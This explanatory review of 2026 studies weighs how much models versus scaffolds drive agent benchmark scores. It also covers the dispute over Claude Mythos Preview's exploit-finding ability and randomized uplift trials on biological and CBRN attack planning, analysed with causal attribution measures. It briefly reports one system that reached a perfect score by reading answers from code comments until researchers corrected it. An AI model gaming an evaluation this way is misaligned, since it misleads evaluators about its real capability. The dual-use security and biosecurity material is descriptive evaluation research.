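Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used public results to estimate how much models and scaffolds each contribute. The main data came from 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source Python projects. A system solves a problem if its repair passes hidden tests. If p is the chance of success, the analysis assumes that

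ln(p / (1 − p)) = average level + model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

The left side is the log-odds of success. The pair effect covers whatever the separate model and scaffold effects don't explain, such as a scaffold that suits one model unusually well. The next step is to compare how widely the three effects vary. Bulut did the same for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal.

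| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, the 35 crossed runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 98 crossed runs | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The scaffold's 38% is unreliable because many combinations of model and scaffold were missing. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds ran only one model. If a model and a scaffold appear only together, the data show only their combined effect, and the statistical method divides it by assumption. For example, if such a system's ability is 3 units above average, the method attributes about 53% of the difference (1.6 units) to the model and 38% (1.1 units) to the scaffold, regardless of their true effects. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model had at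 least two scaffolds and every scaffold had at least two models.

The change probably had other causes besides better crossing. The estimated variance between scaffolds fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the variance between models tripled, from 1.66 to 5.11. Even if the scaffold variance had stayed at 1.19, the scaffold's share would have dropped to 18%. The ten models in the crossed group may have differed more from one another than models on the whole leaderboard do. Estimates from so few models are also imprecise. The plausible range for the scaffold's share was 2% to 39%, which includes the original 38%. The evidence from Terminal-Bench is firmer, since more than half of its models ran in several scaffolds and the range there was 4% to 14%.

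The model's share looks far larger here than in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, whose figures also included differences between tasks. In both, the model explains several times as much as the scaffold.

A component that explains a small share of the variance can still determine whether a system reaches a threshold. In the crossed SWE-bench runs, the standard deviation of the scaffold effect was about 0.92 on the log-odds scale. Replacing an average scaffold with one that is one standard deviation better would raise the chance of solving a medium-difficulty task from 50% to about 72%, compared with about 91% for a model one standard deviation better than average.

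The pair effect can matter too. In a scaffold from the company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53% of the problems, its best result in the crossed group. GPT-4o solved only 26% in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others. Bulut cautions that none of the estimated effects is causal, because teams chose their models and scaffolds together. Scaffolds with the same name can also differ in version or in how many attempts the team allowed.

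An experiment avoids the problem of self-selection. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds, more than 25,000 times in all, on Corral, a collection of simulated research tasks in eight areas of science. The model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, and the scaffold accounted for 1.5%.

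The researchers conclude that better scaffolds alone can't fix the weaknesses they found in the agents' reasoning. But they compared only two scaffolds, both standard ways to let a model call tools, while the models ranged from GPT-4o to the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. A study of three similar models in two very different scaffolds could easily have produced the opposite result.

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to construct inputs that would make real programs run a particular piece of code, a task related to finding security flaws. The agents could check how close each attempt came. Five models ran in both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold.

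| Model | Claude Code | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.3% | 1.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% |

Switching from Claude Code to Terminus 2 lowered the average score by 26 points. Within either scaffold, the best and worst models were at most 21 points apart. At a 20% threshold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passes in both scaffolds, but the other four models pass only in Claude Code. The individual scores are rough, because each system tried each of the 60 tasks only once and some attempts produced no valid score.

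These results don't contradict Bulut's. The runs on the leaderboard date from 2023 to 2026 and include models of very different ability, whereas these five models were all recent. A share of variance depends on the models and scaffolds being compared, so it doesn't measure how much the model matters in general.

### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

A more capable model might depend less on its scaffold, since it can plan and check its own work. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered this prediction in advance and tested it with five models in three scaffolds. GAIA tests general-purpose assistants on questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

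One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checks progress. The last required the model to write a full plan before using any tools. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each Claude model's best and worst scaffold, excluding attempts affected by a software fault.

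| | Haiku 4.5 (weakest) | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions (Level 1) | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Harder questions (Level 2) | 26 | 22 | 28 |

The prediction held only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. If we count the attempts affected by the fault as wrong answers, the gap shrinks from 28 points to 14. The gap was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5.

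Some of the 28-point gap may come from the scaffolds' tools rather than the way they organize the work. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool and text editor that the other two scaffolds had. For Opus, the two planning scaffolds had nearly equal estimated advantages over ReAct, so most of the gap is between scaffolds with different tools. The evidence about Haiku is cleaner because it compares two scaffolds with the same tools. On the easier questions, Haiku did much worse when it had to plan everything first than with the planner, actor and rater.

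Other studies also differ on whether scaffolds help weaker models more. *AI4AI at Test-Time* found that scaffolds helped GPT-5.4-mini more than the stronger Gemini-3.5-flash. In the work on computational separations, larger models could sometimes do without a scaffold. But in *SWE-Test*, GLM-5.2 gained 32 points from Claude Code, while the older GLM-5.1 gained 22.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how much a model needs a scaffold with how much the scaffold improves its score. In the earlier example with two upgrades, the rich scaffold added more to the strong model's score than to the weak model's, yet only the strong model could reach a threshold of 35 without it. A strong model may also gain little on an easy test because it has little room to improve. For example, Opus already answered 83% of the easier GAIA questions correctly with ReAct.

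A strong enough model probably won't need an elaborate scaffold to reach a fixed threshold on a given task, but it may gain a lot from one on harder tasks. A developer who assumes that strong models need only a basic scaffold, and tests a new model that way, could seriously underestimate what it can do.

### When the scaffold does the work

The scaffolds in *AI4AI at Test-Time* helped mainly by moving reasoning from the model into ordinary code and by enforcing the required answer format. If a scaffold takes over enough of the work, the system may not need the model.

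*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The scaffold decided when to retry, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 points, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8, so the model was unnecessary at any threshold up to 96.8.

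The researchers then gave the models control of these decisions and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. The scores of eight models now ranged from 0 to 0.974, where 1 is perfect. The scoring method had to change as well as the scaffold, because the original method gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a dangerous capability more directly in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They wrote a program of about 550 lines containing nine deliberate security flaws, each of a different type. To find the flaws, they then built a system around a model small enough to run on a laptop, with 1.2 billion weights.

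The system combined several copies of the model with handmade components. Some components searched the code for suspicious patterns. Others ran the program on inputs the researchers had prepared, while AddressSanitizer, a standard tool, checked for memory errors. In the comparison, the researchers removed the prepared inputs, the pattern search and a step that corrected the labels on the findings, so the model had to write its own inputs and identify the flawed lines.

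| System | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Model with the handmade components | 9 of 9 |
| Model alone, by pointing to the flawed line | 2 of 9 |
| Model alone, by triggering the flaw | 0 of 9 |

The fairest comparison is between the nine flaws credited to the complete system and the two credited without the handmade components. The complete system got credit for a flaw if it either found the line or triggered the error, and one of the nine, a password written into the code, can't cause a memory error. The difference is still large. At any threshold above two flaws, this model needed at least some of the handmade components. The experiment doesn't show which ones, because it removed them together.

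It is less clear whether the complete system needed the model. The only flaw credited to the model was the password, which a search component that didn't use the model had already found. So the system would probably have found all nine flaws without the model, but Riegler and colleagues don't report a run with the model removed. The model and the search component duplicated each other on the password, just as specialist text and a retrieval tool do when they supply the same fact.

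The researchers also improved the handmade components over five versions while testing them on the same nine flaws. The system found the last flaw only after they wrote a new search rule for that type of flaw. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would do on other software. An early version also reached 100%, but it did so by reading the answers from comments in the code. The researchers noticed this and corrected it.

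The experiment didn't include a larger model, so it can't show whether a strong model would need the handmade components. But it shows that a complete system's score can be a very poor guide to what its model can do. This is one reason the paper argues that whoever assembles such a system should have a duty to assess it.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, the question of whether the model or the scaffold matters more became a public dispute. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected partners because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called the model "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". In an experiment on the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits (programs that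 take advantage of a flaw), while Mythos Preview produced 181.

This is a substitution test in which the model is the component being swapped. It supports the claim that a model stronger than Opus 4.6 was necessary to produce that many exploits in Anthropic's setup. It doesn't show that the scaffold was unnecessary, or that Opus 4.6 would have done as badly in a scaffold designed for it.

Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that sells a system for finding and repairing security flaws, replied in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the lasting advantage lies in the system and the security expertise built into it, not in the model. According to Fort, Anthropic's own scaffold ranked files by how exposed they were to attack, let the model test its ideas, and used AddressSanitizer to confirm crashes.

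AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had publicized, isolated the relevant code and ran small, cheap models on it. All eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion weights at a time, detected a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. A 27-year-old flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder to detect. One small model, GPT-OSS-120b, produced a full explanation of it, another produced a partial one, and a third labeled the code safe.

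After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the FreeBSD flaw when shown the repaired code. AISLE then ran more tests, giving each model three attempts at each version of the code.

| Model | Found the flaw in the original code | Recognized that the repaired code was safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
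| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A program that called all code unsafe would also score three out of three in the middle column. False alarms matter little when someone has already picked out the flawed function, but they become a problem in a search of a whole operating system. If a model wrongly flagged 10% of 10,000 safe functions, someone would have to check 1,000 false reports. Fort takes this as further evidence that the scaffold is important, since it has to filter out such mistakes. That is reasonable, but AISLE's tests didn't include a scaffold that did this filtering.

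Critics objected mainly that AISLE had done the hardest part of the search by isolating the code. Fort had acknowledged this limitation in the original article, and also that the models often received hints. He argued that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in the same way. If so, the tests support the claim that a frontier model isn't necessary to recognize the FreeBSD flaw once something else has found the right function. They don't show that a small model and a scaffold could find the function together.

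Some readers took the result to mean more than this. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* said that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models. It did not mention that the models had received the relevant code.

Giving an agent part of the answer can greatly increase its success rate. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on hundreds of real flaws in open-source software. Claude Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3% of the flaws when it received an input that triggered the flaw and a record of the crash. When it had to find, trigger and repair a flaw by itself, it succeeded in 19.2% of cases. Newer models have narrowed this gap. On a larger set of flaws, GPT-5.4 repaired 87.1% with help and completed the whole process in 65.9% of cases.

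Two other security companies tested models on the OpenBSD flaw with less help. In *Needles and haystacks*, Semgrep gave five models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability. None gave a completely correct answer in eight attempts. Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, pointing to the right function every time but treating it as the main problem only once.

Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* describes a more elaborate scaffold, in which an agent reviewed the code in chunks. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Together, the two companies' results form a small, improvised crossed design.

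| | Whole file, simple request | Review in chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no completely correct answer | found in 3 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.4 | no completely correct answer | never found |

In this table, only the combination of Opus 4.6 and the review in chunks succeeds. Both are but-for causes, because replacing either one with the alternative in the table leads to failure, so it makes little sense to credit just one of them with finding the flaw. The comparison is only suggestive, since the companies ran different numbers of attempts and may have judged the answers differently. Still, Vidoc's result is a counterexample to the claim that finding this flaw requires Mythos Preview, and a better one than AISLE's because the model had less help.

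None of this refutes Anthropic's claim about exploits. AISLE asked models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw but didn't let them write and run an attack. Mythos Preview's attack was too large for the available space, so the model split it across 15 network requests. None of the small models proposed this. Several suggested other ways around the limit, which AISLE didn't test. Fort accepts that exploitation may depend more on frontier models but argues that exploitation matters less to defenders. It matters a great deal to anyone assessing a dangerous capability. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

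Comparisons between finished products don't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's either. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported in June that AISLE had discovered six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview had found one. AISLE did better on this program, but the systems differed in their models and scaffolds, and perhaps in how long they searched, so the result doesn't show which component made the difference.

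Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* has a similar problem. Mythos placed 15th of 17 setups at finding one type of flaw, but it ran in a product designed to look for many types, and Semgrep graded its answers by a different method.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides evidence from outside the companies that sell them. It tested Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later that month, and Riegler and colleagues report the results.

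| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level security tasks | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 3 of 10 attempts | 2 of 10 attempts |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reprints a summary in which the institute called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". Both support Anthropic's view that the model had improved. But a second developer's model completed the same attack within weeks, and a difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be chance. Mythos Preview was therefore not necessary for the capability, although a model of roughly its strength may have been.

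The results also depend on the target. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the institute found Mythos Preview unable to attack well-defended networks reliably on its own. To find out whether such an attack requires a frontier model, testers would need to give a smaller model the best scaffold they could build and run it on the same 32 steps.

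## Uplift studies: is the AI system necessary for what people achieve?

Most of the experiments described so far measure what an AI system can do by itself. But someone making a biological weapon has to do the laboratory work by hand, and could find much of the information without AI. Researchers run uplift trials to measure how much AI adds to what people achieve. They randomly assign some people to use an AI system and others to work without it, give everyone the same task, and compare the results.

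An uplift trial is a but-for test that removes the whole AI system. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, which makes the two groups similar on average. They compare groups because the same beginner can't learn a skill for the first time under both conditions. The trial can therefore show how many more people succeed when they have AI, but it can't identify which of the successful participants would have failed without it.

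The word "uplift" has several meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research institute RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Security Institute uses it for help with real-world harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, a comparison that involves no people.

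### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants used harmless materials to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that does not cause disease.

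Both groups could use the internet, and 77 participants could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received no protocol or technical instruction and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The researchers blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search engines. They also blocked email and messaging for everyone, so the trial measures what AI adds for someone working alone. AI might add less for someone who can ask an experienced friend.

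| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Brackets show 95% intervals. The first row is the main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, and it shows no sign of a benefit. They added the pooled estimate after seeing how few people finished. It combines all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core sequence, and implies an 85.5% probability that AI helps with a typical task of this kind.

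People with AI also got further before failing. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step, except the last one in cloning. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average.

The main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is better evidence against a very large effect, since both intervals have an upper limit of 2.62.

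The participants' opinions show why a trial is better than asking people whether they needed AI. Between the second and eighth weeks, the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less confident that it had helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

### A much larger effect on computer tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when people worked only on a computer. Across eight sets of biology problems, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Novices with AI also beat internet-only experts on three of the four sets the experts attempted.

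*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. This is plausible, but the difference between 4.16 and 1.42 doesn't measure how much harder it is for AI to help in a laboratory, because the studies used different tasks and one ratio compares accuracies while the other compares success rates.

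In the computer study, the models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. In an essay for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, explains that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. They may underestimate what the model could do for people with more practice or better tools. For example, 40% of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who uploaded more images, or used AI more, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

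### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

One common explanation for the laboratory result is that beginners lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that text conveys poorly. Another is that the models of mid-2025 gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, an organization that studies biological risks, tested these explanations on the cloning task by reading the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

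Before doing any cloning by hand, participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and the right method for joining them. A computer can do this part of the task. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many of those 56 had requested both right and wrong fragments, then used the wrong ones. The new analysis counts what each person used in their last attempt.

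| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Started with access to AI | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In the original count, 12 of the 56 people who chose correctly (21%) succeeded at the hands-on stage. In the new count, 12 of 29 did (41%). Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had the wrong plan and 17 had the right one. Both explanations are therefore partly correct, and planning errors account for more of the failures than the first analysis suggested.

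Some of the 31 would have failed even with better advice, because success required both a correct plan and adequate laboratory skill, and some people may have lacked both. If all 60 had started with the right plan and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That figure is probably too high, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Some of the wrong plans may also have resulted from unclear questions, which the 2025 models handled poorly.

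Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. This substitution test suggests that a new trial would find more uplift, so the laboratory trial is a poor guide to current models. However, the test can't show what a beginner would do with the better answers.

### Trials that end with a written plan

Researchers can't let participants carry out an attack, so in some trials participants only plan one. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model and others an ordinary search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

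The researchers defined "material uplift" before they collected any data. An improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least 10% of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to revise an earlier plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard.

However, the experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level for 19% to 69% of the plans, depending on the type of weapon. A model can therefore give excellent instructions without being necessary, because people may find equally good ones elsewhere or be unable to use them.

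In the test of revised plans, people wrote their plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second. No group revised its plans without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day's work. Researchers could separate the effect of AI from the effect of the extra day by adding a group that revises its plans with only a search engine.

After the study, the developer added safety examples to the model's training and updated the system that filters its content. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a new test. Because the developer made both changes together, the new test can't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

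### From a ratio to a probability

American courts have a rule of thumb for applying group results to one person. In cases about toxic substances, they use the relative risk, which is the rate of a disease among people exposed to the substance divided by the rate among people not exposed. According to a draft comment in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, courts have generally held that a relative risk above two is enough for a jury to consider whether the substance caused a particular person's disease.

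The number two comes from a short calculation. Let p₁ be the share of people who succeed with AI and p₀ the share who succeed without it, so that the relative risk RR is p₁/p₀. The extra successes with AI are p₁ − p₀. As a share of all successes with AI, they are

attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (RR − 1) / RR

For example, if 100 out of 1,000 people would succeed without AI and 142 would succeed with it, the relative risk is 1.42. The 42 extra successes are about 30% of all 142 successes. When the relative risk is above two, the extra successes are more than half of the total, which matches the usual standard of proof in civil cases, "more likely than not".

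| Result from the laboratory trial | Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 20% |
| Typical task, pooled estimate | 1.42 | 30% |
| Upper end of the pooled interval | 2.62 | 62% |

The pooled estimate is below the courts' threshold, but its interval extends above it, so the trial doesn't establish which side of the threshold the true value is on. The answer also depends on the task. If an attack required three steps, each with a relative risk of 1.42, and success at each step were independent of the others, the relative risk for completing all three would be 1.42³, or about 2.9. The actual tasks did not combine this way, since the same statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence.

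The American Law Institute presents the rule as reasonable when there is no more specific evidence about the person. It notes that scientists have no method for working out from a group study what caused one person's disease. In a case about AI, a record of the conversation may provide more specific evidence. A record showing that a chatbot corrected a mistake the person had been making for weeks is more informative about that person than an average over 153 others.

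### When the attributable fraction is the probability of necessity

The computer scientists Jin Tian and Judea Pearl studied the probability of necessity. In an uplift trial, this is the chance that someone who used AI and succeeded would have failed without it. It equals the attributable fraction if two conditions hold:

- **No confounding:** the people with AI are otherwise like the people without it.
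- **Monotonicity:** AI never makes anyone fail who would have succeeded without it.

Random assignment removes confounding within a trial, apart from chance differences. It doesn't guarantee that real attackers resemble the participants, who were mostly undergraduates in the laboratory trial. Monotonicity is more doubtful, because some participants received wrong advice that they might have avoided by reading a textbook.

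The table shows two invented groups of 100 people. In both, 12 would succeed with AI and 6 without it, so a trial could not tell the groups apart.

| What would happen to each person | AI makes nobody fail | AI makes some people fail |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with or without AI | 6 | 2 |
| Succeeds only with AI | 6 | 10 |
| Succeeds only without AI | 0 | 4 |
| Fails with or without AI | 88 | 84 |
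| Probability of necessity | 6/12 = 50% | 10/12 = 83% |

The attributable fraction is 50% in both groups, but the probability of necessity is higher if AI makes some people fail. The net gain of six hides ten people who needed AI and four whom it misled. Without monotonicity, a randomized trial can only place the probability of necessity within a range:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − p₀) / p₁

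A negative lower limit becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1. For cell culture, the observed success rates give a range of 20% to 65%, before allowing for chance. A relative risk above two therefore guarantees that AI was more likely than not necessary for a typical success in the group, but a lower one doesn't rule this out.

The probability of necessity also leaves out people who used AI but did not need it. Suppose someone successfully follows a chatbot's instructions but would have found the same instructions online without it. The chatbot was a NESS cause of their success (a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions) but not a but-for cause. The relative risk in a trial could be 1 even if everyone in the AI group relied on AI.

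### Why a ratio of accuracies does not fit the formula

Putting 4.16 into the formula gives 76%, but this is not the probability that AI was necessary for a person to succeed. The formula is for the share of people who reached a defined outcome, while accuracy measures how well they scored. If each answer is either right or wrong, 76% can at most be interpreted as the share of right answers that AI added.

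Suppose everyone without AI scores 10% on a test, and everyone with AI scores 41.6%. The ratio of accuracies is 4.16, but the attributable fraction depends on the score a person needs to complete the dangerous task.

| Score needed | People who pass without AI | People who pass with AI | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | all | all | 0% |
| 30% | none | all | 100% |
| 50% | none | none | undefined |

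To use the formula, researchers would have to set a passing score in advance and report how many people in each group reached it. They would also need evidence that people who pass can carry out the real task.

### Why these trials cannot single out a component

In the laboratory trial, "access to AI" combined several components. Participants could choose between models from three companies or use them together. They also received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which OpenAI and Anthropic released during the trial. The researchers used versions without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Comparing people who preferred different models would not isolate a model's effect, because participants chose which models to use.

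Even a large difference between the groups would not have shown whether it came from specialist training data, fine-tuning or the tools in the chat interface. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends keeping the model version fixed during a trial and treating the result as evidence about one configuration rather than about AI in general. Fixing the version would make it easier to describe what was tested, but the trial would still measure only the combined effect of the components.

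Researchers could give each group a system with a different component missing, but they would need many more people. To detect a rise in the success rate from p₀ to p₁, the number of people in each group is about

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 6% to 12%, n is 356, more than four times the size of each group in the laboratory trial. The guidelines recommend limiting the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises n to about 600.

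### A trial with four AI systems

A factorial trial tests every combination of two or more components. Researchers could separate the effects of specialist text in the training data (D) and a retrieval tool (R) by randomly assigning people to four AI systems built on the same competent base model (B). A fifth group would have only the internet. The success rates in the table are invented and follow the rule of the three-component system.

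| | No retrieval tool | Retrieval tool |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist text filtered out | 6% | 12% |
| Specialist text included | 12% | 12% |

If the internet group also has a success rate of 6%, an ordinary uplift trial of the full system finds a relative risk of two. As before, only removing both components eliminates the uplift. Each component adds 3 percentage points on average. To show that the components can replace each other, researchers also need to report the interaction: D adds 6 points without R and 0 with it.

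Detecting that interaction with the same error rates would take about 814 people in each of the four AI groups, or more than 3,200 in total. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million with 153 people. In the essay for METR, Righetti writes that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model for the same participants to use is straightforward. Recruiting 20 times as many participants would be harder, because each one needs laboratory space for weeks.

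If participants can use the internet, they can paste specialist text into the chat themselves, so the group without R effectively has R too. The researchers could prevent this by blocking the internet for all four AI groups, but the trial would then be less realistic.

A cheaper approach could be to test many combinations of components on the parts of a task that people do on a computer, such as choosing DNA fragments, and then run a laboratory trial only on the combinations that differ most. Recording how far each person gets, as Hong and colleagues did, also provides more information per participant than recording only who finishes.

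### Compared with the internet or with rival models?

An uplift trial with an internet-only control group measures how much an AI system helps people compared with having no AI. Developers deciding whether to release a model often ask about marginal risk instead, so their baseline also includes other companies' models. The same system can trigger concern under the first baseline but not the second if it helps people much more than the internet alone but little more than the models they could already use.

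In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI assessed the marginal risk of Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open-weight models and almost twice the 31% reference score for human experts. But four of the other models scored at least 60%, so by this measure Beam added very little.

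Reflection AI also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education beyond school. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that once caused a pandemic, and an expert graded the plans.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
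| People who scored above zero | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The average score with Kimi K3 was more than 16 times as high, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85% of that group's total. The share of people who scored above zero differed only by a factor of two. This is another reason not to use a ratio of average scores in the formula for the attributable fraction.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion is fair for the 17 people who scored zero, since AI can't have raised their scores. To judge it for the other three, we would need to know how similar people would have done with only a search engine, and the trial had no such group. The trial is better suited to testing the narrower claim that Beam helps no more than Kimi K3, although 20 people are too few to establish even that.

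The case for judging a model by its marginal risk is a but-for argument. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one prevents no attacks and deprives defenders and researchers of a useful tool. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept this argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They recommend the most intensive testing for models more capable than the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below that level. Tse and Galeev work at Concordia AI, a safety organization, and their co-authors at Z.AI develop the GLM models, two of which Reflection AI used in its comparison.

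An open-weight model may add a lot of risk even if it only matches the best closed model, because a company can monitor a closed model's users and block dangerous requests but can't do this for an open-weight model. Reflection AI accounts for this by comparing its model with other open-weight models.

The main objection is that small increases add up. As an invented example, suppose companies treat an increase of less than 2 percentage points in novices' success rate as immaterial, and each new model raises that rate by 1.5 points over the last. Each model's increase would be treated as immaterial, even as the total increase grew well past 2 points.

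| Available to novices | Success rate | Increase over the previous row | Increase over the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet alone | 6% | – | – |
| First model | 7.5% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second model | 9% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Third model | 10.5% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Fourth model | 12% | 1.5 | 6 |

Each model's improvement over the previous one looks immaterial, but together the four models double the success rate. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers regularly review the cumulative trend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry.

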